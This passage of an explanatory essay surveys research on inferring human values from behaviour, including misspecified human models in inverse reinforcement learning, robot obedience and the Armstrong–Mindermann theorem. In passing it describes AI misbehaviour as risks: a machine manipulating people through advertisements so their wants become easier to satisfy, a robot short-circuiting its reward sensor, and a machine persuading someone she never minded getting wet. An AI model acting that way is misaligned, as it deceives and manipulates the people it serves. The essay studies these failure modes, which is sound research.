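More data usually corrects a statistical error, but here six days of data made the observer more confident in a false conclusion. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* compares this problem to fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. Extra points fix the line's position more precisely, but the line is still straight. Its slope also depends on which part of the curve the points came from, so a line that fits well there can be badly wrong elsewhere.

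Steinhardt and Evans also show that a model can predict someone's behaviour well while being wrong about their values, as happened in Shah and colleagues' grid worlds. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who knows about the goal but slightly misunderstands her plan might get two days wrong and score 98. Choosing by accuracy would then favour the first observer, who is wrong about what she wants. The mistake shows up only when something changes. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first observer will expect her to ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

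Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that, in real life, the way a student studies would show whether she was preparing for an exam or reading textbooks for fun. They think this is reasonable but not certain. For comparison, linguists expected that language models using grammatical structure would predict text better than models treating it as a plain sequence of words, but the plain-sequence models did better.

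Steinhardt's partial remedy is to judge a model by its predictions in many situations, including ones unlike those it was fitted to. This would show that the boring-task theory is wrong, but it would not reveal an error that a person makes in every situation.

### How much error the theory allows

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard human models still let an observer infer a reward function close enough to the true one. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how often the person takes each action. Their looser standard for "close enough" requires the two reward functions to agree on the best policies, and their stricter one requires them to rank every policy in the same order.

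An observer who assumes perfect rationality can tolerate no error in that assumption, even on the looser standard. On the same standard, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function with the right best policies for anyone whose most frequent action in each situation is the best one, whatever the pattern of her other actions. If Nora takes her umbrella on 60% of the mornings when she should, the observer will correctly infer that taking it is best, even if the formula predicts 97%. But if a chess player walks into a trap nine times out of ten, her most frequent move isn't the best one and the guarantee doesn't apply. On the stricter standard, the Boltzmann observer can be wrong only about β.

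None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it the next day. If tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as today, a visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000, or zero. Adding this reward and penalty to a person's reward function would not change her behaviour, so an observer who assumes a rate of 0.9 can't tell whether they belong there. But if her true rate is 0.91, they make a visit worth −10. If the observer has included them, the inferred reward function implies that she should avoid the room, even if she would enjoy it a little. Larger rewards and penalties can make the harm arbitrarily large, so no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe.

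Errors about how the world works cause the same problem. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 on a fair coin is worth nothing on average and does not affect behaviour. If the coin lands on the winning side 51% of the time, the bet is worth 20 on average.

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not, and they guessed that a small error in the discount rate would probably do little harm. They tested that guess in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) by measuring the distance between reward functions, from 0 if they rank all policies identically to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". Even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the effects of actions can put the inferred reward function at least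 0.5 away from the true one.

They also prove that slightly misjudging how often a person takes each action can lead to an error close to 1. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee to tea. If β is 2 and the drinks differ in value by 0.01, the first person chooses tea 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. An observer whose model is off by one percentage point can therefore get the preference backwards.

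For someone who really is nearly indifferent, that mistake hardly matters, although the distance measure gives it the worst possible score. But a person who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly would behave the same way, and for her the mistake would be serious.

### The case for optimism

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it begins with a damaging case of its own. A person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She is noisily rational, except that if her θ is close to 0, she enormously overvalues a tiny range of numbers right next to 1. The range is so narrow that her behaviour is almost identical to what the observer's model predicts. But if the observer sees only one choice,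 and it lies in that range, the observer will infer that θ is close to 1.

This requires the quirk to fall exactly on the action that the observer happened to see, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They then prove a guarantee under two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, called *log-concavity*, means roughly that as θ rises steadily, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again. Under these assumptions,

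average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

*D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choices, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant *c* measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. Halving *D* halves the limit on the error, so a more accurate human model gives a tighter guarantee. The second assumption can fail in ordinary cases. In a three-by-three grid, Hong and colleagues found a situation where going up is best if the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between.

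Hong and colleagues also show that a small error in the discount rate causes at most a proportionally small *D*. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which concerns the worst case across a wide range of possible reward functions, including ones with rooms that give 900 and take away 1,000. Hong and colleagues rule out such rooms by assuming that only one reward function fits best, and they measure error by the distance between the two values of θ. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

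The guarantee can also be very loose. If a person has five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a true discount rate of 0.98, and the observer assumes a rate of 0.97, the formula limits *D* only to about 167. For comparison, *D* is 0.69 when a person always does the same thing and the model predicts a coin flip. So the guarantee shows that the error will shrink as the model improves, but not that it is already small.

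Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that small errors in the assumed human model often cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. In three grid worlds, simulated people discounted future rewards too steeply or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, they misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly. This held in every simulation. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the observer's model was changed step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

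In every one of these tests the observer had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the strange reward functions that cause the damage in Skalse and Abate's theorems could not arise. The experiments therefore support using these methods where designers already know nearly everything about the goal, as when a pilot is trying to land, but they are weak evidence about inferring what someone wants from life.

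*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gets good results by limiting the person's mistakes. It assumes she is slightly mistaken about the task, so that a reward function close to the true one explains her behaviour in every environment under study. The reward function the observer learns then works about as well in those environments as the person herself does. Someone who repeatedly falls into a trap wouldn't meet this condition if the reward function that best explains her behaviour rewards falling into it.

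### When biases help the observer

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that an observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more about her values than if she were perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, a driver has to merge into a lane of traffic. A driver who plans well merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver pulls off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. Chan and colleagues gave the observer four possible reward functions to choose between. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the observer gave the true one a typical probability of 25% (converted from logarithmic scores, like Centaur's),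 no better than guessing. When they planned three steps ahead, the probability was 50%.

Random errors can help for the same reason. For example, the film viewer's occasional comedies and documentaries showed how strongly she preferred thrillers. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations an observer learns nothing from perfectly rational behaviour about which of the possible reward functions a person has, but can identify the right one by watching Boltzmann-rational behaviour for long enough.

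In randomly generated worlds, every bias except a distorted response to gains and losses allowed an observer, at some strength of the bias, to infer human values better than perfect rationality did. This advantage depended on the observer knowing the bias. An observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes reached worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. An observer that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength usually still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than treating it as noise.

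This is encouraging for building human models, since it suggests that a rough description of the right error is more useful than a precise description of the wrong one. Like Hong and colleagues' experiments, though, these tests gave the observer few reward functions to consider, at most 64 in the random worlds. The people were also all simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't have tested real people properly because nobody knows a real person's reward function.

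### Working with a doubtful model

An observer that isn't sure of its human model can keep several. Suppose the observer in the shop allows a 20% chance that the shop has stopped selling A altogether, and the shopper buys B every time she visits:

| Purchases of B in a row | Sure that both are on sale | Allows a 20% chance that A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 68% |
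| 30 | over 99.99% | 52% |

The figures are the probability that she prefers B. The second observer also moves towards the wrong answer at first, then corrects itself. Someone who prefers B should still buy A about one time in eight, so thirty purchases of B without a single A suggest that A isn't there. The observer ends up close to 50%, where it started, which is correct because it has learned nothing about her tastes. More data helps this observer only because its list of possible explanations included the true one from the beginning.

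If the true explanation isn't among the observer's models, the observer has to notice that none of them fits. Freedman and colleagues point out that a person sometimes does something the observer thought impossible, and that a robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. Such an action is clear evidence that the models are wrong, but it is rare, especially for a Boltzmann observer, which gives every available action a nonzero probability.

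*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. If the robot's model of her is right and she sometimes gives bad orders, acting on its best estimate of her preferences does better on average than always obeying. The worse her orders, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot also needs longer to learn her preferences from them.

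A robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders can do worse than one that simply obeys if its model of her is wrong. Milli and colleagues describe each option by its *features*, such as price or speed, and her preferences as weights on those features. They found that if the robot acts on the preferences that make her orders most probable, an error about β, the measure of how rational she is, does no harm because it changes only the scale of the weights. If the model leaves out a feature she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than if it had simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, because more sets of preferences can explain an order, and it still does better than a robot that always obeys.

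A robot can sometimes detect that its model of a person's values is missing a feature. Suppose it knows only the price and speed of three trains. One is cheap and fast, one is expensive and slow, and the third is exactly halfway between them in both. Its owner orders the third. Whatever weights she puts on price and speed, the third train's value is the average of the other two, so it can't be better than both. She probably cares about something else, such as a quiet carriage. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If its model favours refusing that order, the robot should suspect the model is wrong and obey.

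Milli and colleagues' advice to consider more features than necessary is in some tension with the lesson from Hong and colleagues, whose observers were safe partly because they considered so few reward functions. A designer has to weigh the risk of including too many features against the risk of leaving out something the owner cares about, and for a robot that takes orders, the second seems more dangerous. The test also catches only orders that no weights can explain, so an owner who always books the slow train because she misreads the timetable will look like someone who enjoys long journeys.

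The simplest remedy is often to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this, using targeted explanations to correct a robot's mistaken rewards. For the shopper, one question about whether A was in stock would be more informative than thirty purchases. Questions about the situation are also easier to answer honestly than questions about values, since few people have a reason to lie about what was in stock. They work less well when the person doesn't know the answer either. The shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts can't report that she missed them, so the robot would have to show her both packs and ask which she wants.

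## Why even perfect prediction of behaviour leaves values open

Better data, better human models and well-chosen questions help an observer predict what a person will do. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano asked what problem would remain if prediction were perfect. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what one person would do after any possible series of experiences. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem, and thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

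The table shows that Nora will leave her umbrella in the hall tomorrow, what she would say if a neighbour asked her why, and how she would react to getting soaked. But it doesn't mark any of these entries as mistakes. With the table, a machine could imitate Nora perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

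Machine learning usually improves a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, which doesn't help when the predictions are already right. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the method that predicted behaviour best inferred nearly useless rewards.

Christiano thinks cognitive science could conceivably answer the question but will more likely show that it is badly defined. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue for them. The problem is much smaller in narrow tasks such as driving, where a simple model of human error is about right, but Christiano doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

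### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Some ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the person plans. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which option is best. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces to work by Ng and others in 1999. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. Then, whenever the person moves from *s* to *s*′, add this to her reward:

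γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is how much tomorrow counts compared with today. When she arrives in a situation, she gains γ times its potential. When she leaves it the next day, she loses the whole potential, but a loss a day later counts only γ times as much, so the two cancel. Over a long enough life, she is left with minus the potential of the situation she started in, whatever she does. The room that gives 900 for entering and takes away 1,000 for leaving is an example, with a potential of 1,000 and γ at 0.9.

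Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is nearly the only ambiguity if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows her β, her discount rate and how her environment works. The only other change to her reward function that would leave her behaviour the same is to move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither ambiguity matters in the environment where the observer watched her, because all the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order. Watching a perfectly rational person reveals less, because the observer learns which policies are best for her but usually not how she would rank the others.

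Problems arise when a machine uses the inferred reward function in a different setting. If the machine plans with a discount rate even slightly different from the person's, visits to the room no longer have a value of exactly zero, just as when an observer gets her rate wrong. A small change in the effects of actions can likewise make a fair bet favourable or unfavourable. Skalse and Abate prove that, after either kind of change, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can rank policies in almost opposite orders.

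Economists deal with this ambiguity by assuming they know the value of one action in every situation. Kang shows that this assumption is enough to recover all the other rewards when the model of the person is right. In a well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the assumed value was the cost of a new engine.

### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an observer that, like Christiano's, knows a person's whole policy and how her environment works. They point out that watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. This may not work if the person might be irrational.

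Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even Christiano's complete table of human behaviour doesn't rule out any values.

Most of the planners that make this true are absurd, but some are quite simple. Suppose our chess player wants to win, looks three moves ahead, and walks into a trap. Each row of this table accounts for every move she makes in every game:

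| Planner | Reward function | The losing move | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks three moves ahead | 1 for a win | A mistake | Warn her about the trap |
| Indifferent: produces her moves whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Neither good nor bad | Nothing, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she in fact makes, 0 for any other | Just what she wanted | Let her play as she does |
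| Reversed greedy: picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she in fact makes, 0 for any other | As bad as all her other moves | Stop her making the moves she chooses |
| Reversed look-ahead: treats rewards as penalties, then looks three moves ahead | −1 for a win | A lucky success | Help her lose |

Asking her doesn't help either, because the observer's table already contained her answer, which is that she wanted to win. If she is greedy, she gave that answer because she wanted to at that moment, and if she is reversed, she gave it by mistake.

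The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. It depends on β times the value of an action, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive rather than inferring it from the data.

Knowing more about how an agent works doesn't always settle what it values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post by Armstrong, describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then press a second button until somebody presses the switch again. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch makes it malfunction. Perhaps it wants to press the second and starts out broken, or wants to do whatever the switch indicates. Reading the whole program doesn't rule out any of these interpretations.

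The choice of assumption about human rationality matters most when a machine can change people's behaviour. Suppose a machine's advertisements get someone to buy a gadget she had no use for. If the machine assumes that she is fully rational, it will conclude that people who see the advertisements want the gadget, and that it has helped her. If it assumes that the advertisements disrupt her planning, it will conclude that it has harmed her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the machine may have a reason to manipulate her even if it assigns the first assumption a low probability, because her new wants may be much easier to satisfy than her old ones.

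*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of people's choices in economic games, concludes that researchers can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the study's method starts from a model of how players reason and choose, while the theorem is about an observer who isn't entitled to assume such a model.

### The cost of complete ignorance

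In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out how badly a machine can do when it has no reliable information about rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the reward signal could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as a similar signal, which the person's planner may have distorted in any way.

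Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose a machine plays 100 games for our chess player and can force any result. She gets 1 point for the result she wants, half a point for a draw and nothing otherwise. If the machine's play would earn *G* points for someone who wants to win, it would earn 100 − *G* for someone who wants to lose. The most either could get is 100, so the machine's regret is 100 − *G* in the first case and *G* in the second. These add up to 100, so at least one must be 50 or more. The machine can limit its regret to 50 by drawing every game, which is the best it can guarantee.

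This bound is a worst case, which applies to a machine that has no idea which wants are more likely. A machine that is 99% sure she wants to win should win every game, and its expected regret would be only 1. Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, because if any distortion is possible, the signal has no connection with the truth.

An observer using Bayes' rule needs a prior probability for each planner as well as for each reward function. Scientists choosing between theories that fit the data often give simpler ones a higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that favouring simplicity doesn't work for choosing between pairs of planners and reward functions.

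### Does the simplest explanation win?

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Applying a planner to a reward function gives a policy, so a planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour cannot be much simpler than her policy. But a few extra instructions can turn a program for the policy into a program for the indifferent pair or the greedy pair.

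Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, and each of these conversions takes at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits is at least 999,900 bits long, and the indifferent pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, so the sensible pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than the indifferent one. Reversing a pair adds even fewer bits, because it takes only two minus signs.

Program lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which all the conversions above are short. Ordinary languages qualify, since picking the best item from a list takes little more than a loop and a comparison. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open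 problem. They therefore prove only that, in a reasonable language, the lengths of the indifferent and greedy pairs are within a constant of the shortest that fit.

Pairs of similar length can have very different probabilities. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so if the sensible pair were only 20 bits shorter than its rivals, the observer would favour it over each of them by about a million to one. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be longer than the indifferent one. They argue for this but call it a conjecture.

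One argument that the sensible pair of values and decision process takes longer to describe than the policy is that human errors are very detailed. In a well-known experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of human error would have to include such details for every product and every person. But the policy already contains all of this behaviour, so the detail doesn't show that the pair's description is longer.

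A better argument is that deciding what counts as an error requires judgements that can't be derived from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. Each independent yes-or-no judgement adds about one bit to the description of the sensible pair. With thousands of them, that pair would be thousands of bits longer than the indifferent one, and a preference for simplicity would weigh heavily against it. If a few general principles settled most cases, the extra length would be small. Nobody has counted how many independent judgements are needed.

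They also point out that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for separating what someone wants from the mistakes they make, and that every attempt has failed. They note that this is evidence, but not proof, that no such rule exists.

The conjecture could still be false. If the brain contains something like goals and a process that searches for ways to reach them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already describe both, and specifying the sensible pair would add almost no length. Christiano's description of the brain as a mess of interacting processes counts against this. Even if the shortest program contained something like goals, they might be urges, such as an addict's craving for a cigarette, rather than the person's values.

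The choice between theories that make identical predictions matters more for human values than for physics. The argument may also seem to prove too much, because a physicist could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways, yet simplicity works well enough in physics. For instance, the laws could produce the actual history whatever the starting conditions were. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, replies with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but engineers could use either and build the same things. Two accounts of a person's wants can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one will do very different things from a machine that acts on the other.

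A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, she would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. On another, she is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since after trying it she would be happy and want more. Each account fits everything she does if it is paired with a suitable model of her irrationality.

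Some researchers use simplicity to reach a view close to the indifferent pair. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and that their preferences result from this process rather than cause their behaviour. It claims to explain, with fewer assumptions, everything that preference-based theories explain. Even if it is right, a machine meant to help someone would still have to decide which of her constructed preferences to serve.

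### Other measures of simplicity, and the reviewers' objections

Judging the complexity of the planner and the reward function separately, instead of as a pair, makes matters worse, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but an observer could still combine them. The observer could use the indifferent pair for the player's openings and the greedy pair for her endgames, and move the boundary until the combination met the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such proposals they have heard have no justification beyond avoiding the theorem.

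Counting running time would penalise the greedy planner, but not the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once per move. The greedy planner checks the reward of every legal move, and computing each reward means running the policy again, so with 30 legal moves it is about 30 times as slow as the policy itself. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the slowdown adds only about five bits. Another adds the running time itself, which gives a much larger penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the slowdown by allowing the planner to read the program that computes the rewards. The planner can then detect that this program is just the policy in a wrapper, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof that this works.

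One of the paper's three NeurIPS reviewers, commenting on an earlier draft, objected that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on people, and that existing methods perform well enough even when they don't recover the true reward function (NeurIPS, 2018). The second point is a fair defence of those methods when a machine only has to match a skilled person, but it doesn't help with Christiano's problem, where the machine has to do better.

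Another reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem about half-maximal regret, and suggested that the paper concentrate on simplicity. This reviewer also called the claim that the sensible pair is more complex a strong assumption that the draft didn't justify. The reply convinced the reviewer, and the final version presents the claim as a conjecture. The same reviewer also objected that being among the simplest pairs means little if the allowance is large, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. That objection still applies, since the published version doesn't say how large the allowance is.

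### How people come to agree

The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that people can't have learned them from observation alone. Evolution and upbringing could both supply them. But agreement doesn't show that these assumptions are correct, and Griffiths's remark that people overrate each other's rationality suggests that some are not.

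The philosopher Donald Davidson met a similar problem when he asked how anyone could learn to understand an unknown language. Suppose an interpreter notices that a speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but it could mean that the sun is shining if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter hears only what she says, which depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, just as her actions depend on both her reward function and her planner. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, which says the interpreter must assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this assumption was unavoidable, because without it the interpreter could not attribute any particular beliefs to the speaker.

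Charity rules out the reversed pairs, because a player who wants to lose but whose planner keeps making her win would fail by her own standards in nearly every game. But charity about her reasoning doesn't rule out the greedy pair, under which she is perfectly rational, since she makes exactly the moves she wants. We reject that account because we don't know anyone who wants individual chess moves for their own sake. So charity has to cover wants too, and Davidson did ask interpreters to assume that people are drawn to what is good, again by the interpreter's own standards. This works well between people who are alike, but less well for someone with unusual tastes, such as a heavy smoker who really does like smoking.

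The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we understand things by taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us anticipate how bears might behave as the climate changes, whatever is going on in their brains.

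The intentional stance helps to explain why people settle on the sensible account of the chess player. "She wants to win but sees only three moves ahead" is short, and it predicts her moves in positions where nobody has watched her play. The greedy pair can't do this, because someone has to know all her moves before they can write down which ones she rewards. Real observers have little data, so preferring simple explanations helps them more than the theorem might suggest. But it helps them predict her moves without settling what she wants, because "She wants to lose but always does the opposite of what would achieve it" predicts those moves just as well and is barely longer. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could do equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

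One could also fix the planner by definition. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a theory in which every agent always optimises the same quantity, called expected free energy. An agent can seem irrational only because of false beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in the model. On this theory, the player who fell into the trap planned perfectly, but she may have believed the move was safe or had an odd taste for it. The observer still has no unique answer. Alice's call at the poker table fitted two combinations of beliefs and wants, and she planned perfectly in both.

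### What behaviour reveals about new situations

Christiano's observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A real observer sees her in only some situations and has to predict what she will do in others. Bellot and colleagues ask how much such an observer can predict in a favourable case, where an AI agent always chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions wherever the observer has watched it, and that the observer can measure how well each decision turned out.

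In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Then patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of them had before. For that 40%, the observer has seen that B always works and A works half the time. Nobody has seen what happens when the drug brings everyone else to the same level. The AI may believe that B will work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%, or that B will work for 40% and A for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite prescriptions.

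The observer can conclude only that the AI thinks B's advantage over A is between −40 and +80 percentage points. The range would be narrower if the new conditions had been common before. Suppose 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, and the patients in that group for whom B worked made up 60% of all patients, compared with 40% for A. Even if A worked for all of the remaining 10% and B for none of them, B would still be ahead by 60 to 50, so the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for when this is possible and show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer doesn't know how the environment will change, it can't rule out any decision, however much data it has.

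Some of the agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have worked out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are fair in this sense. An observer therefore can't conclude from behaviour that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair. The agent's beliefs about how much harm its decisions do are easier to infer, though only approximately.

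These results depend on the observer being able to measure what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical test at least 90% of the time when the test shows that a patient is healthy. The lower bound on B's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 percentage points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the test, it can't infer anything about what the AI will prescribe in the new conditions.

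## Extra assumptions and evidence that could separate values from errors

An observer needs a normative assumption to decide whether a chess player's losing moves were mistakes or what she wanted. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017) defines this as any assumption that favours one pair of planner and reward function over another pair that produces the same behaviour. It can act like a prior, or like an extra rule for updating when the observer sees a certain kind of event. Since observation can't supply it, Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. People can still judge an assumption by how well it accounts for human wants, and most candidates work well in some cases and badly in others.

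### What people say about their own choices

People often pass judgement on what they have done. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" is reporting both what she wanted and that she failed to get it. Armstrong's first candidate is the assumption that such regrets are accurate. (This is the ordinary feeling of regret, not the technical measure.)

In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Because she didn't choose the gift, these remarks are her only behaviour, and she might make them for any reason, such as liking to sound pleased about swords. Her behaviour therefore fits either preference between the gifts. An observer who assumes that her complaint is sincere can conclude that she wanted the sword.

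The observer still can't tell whether she is rational. She may want the sword and say so, or she may want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth every time. Armstrong proposes letting her do something that changes her chance of getting the sword. If she repeatedly tries to get it and is pleased each time she gets it, the simplest explanation is that she is good at both pursuing her aims and describing them. A preference for simple explanations can't separate values from errors by itself, but it helps once her regrets have established what she wants.

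People don't always mean what they say. If a beloved but formal relative had given her the iPhone, she would probably have said she was delighted. The observer therefore needs to know when people are sincere, and a long list of exceptions would remove the advantage of simplicity.

Sincere regret can also follow a good decision. When the chance of rain is 5%, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.5 for Nora and taking it has a loss of 1, so she should leave it. If it rains, she will still wish she had taken it. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own decision, as when someone says that she knew it was wrong at the time. Regret about the decision is much better evidence of an error. A machine that relied on regret alone might also learn to prevent regret instead of mistakes, for example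 by persuading Nora that she never minded getting wet.

Corrections are often better evidence of error than regrets. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes people as departing from rationality when they take actions they would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. If a chess player asks to take back a move after someone shows her the opponent's reply, the move comes close to fitting that description. But this holds only if new information changed her mind. If Nora returns a raincoat after a friend laughs at it, she may have learned that it looks silly, or she may have given in to pressure. People also correct only the errors they notice, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases.

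Asking people directly what they want runs into similar problems. People lie and mislead, and they can be wrong about themselves. Researchers could train a machine on statements labelled as true or false, but whoever writes the labels can be biased too. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018) suggests trusting statements more in some circumstances than in others. A sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office. Nearly everyone would accept this, but their agreement rests on what they already believe about people.

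Even honest answers depend on how questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 survey study by Schuman and Ludwig as evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Suppose someone says that she should be free to practise the piano late in the evening. On another day, an interviewer first asks whether her neighbour should be free to play the drums at that hour. She says no and then, to be consistent, says that she shouldn't play the piano either. Her second answer may be closer to her values because she has now thought about fairness, or the interviewer may have pushed her into agreeing to a rule that she doesn't care about. An observer who wants a single answer has to decide whether this kind of consistency is part of her values.

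### Rules for setting some choices aside

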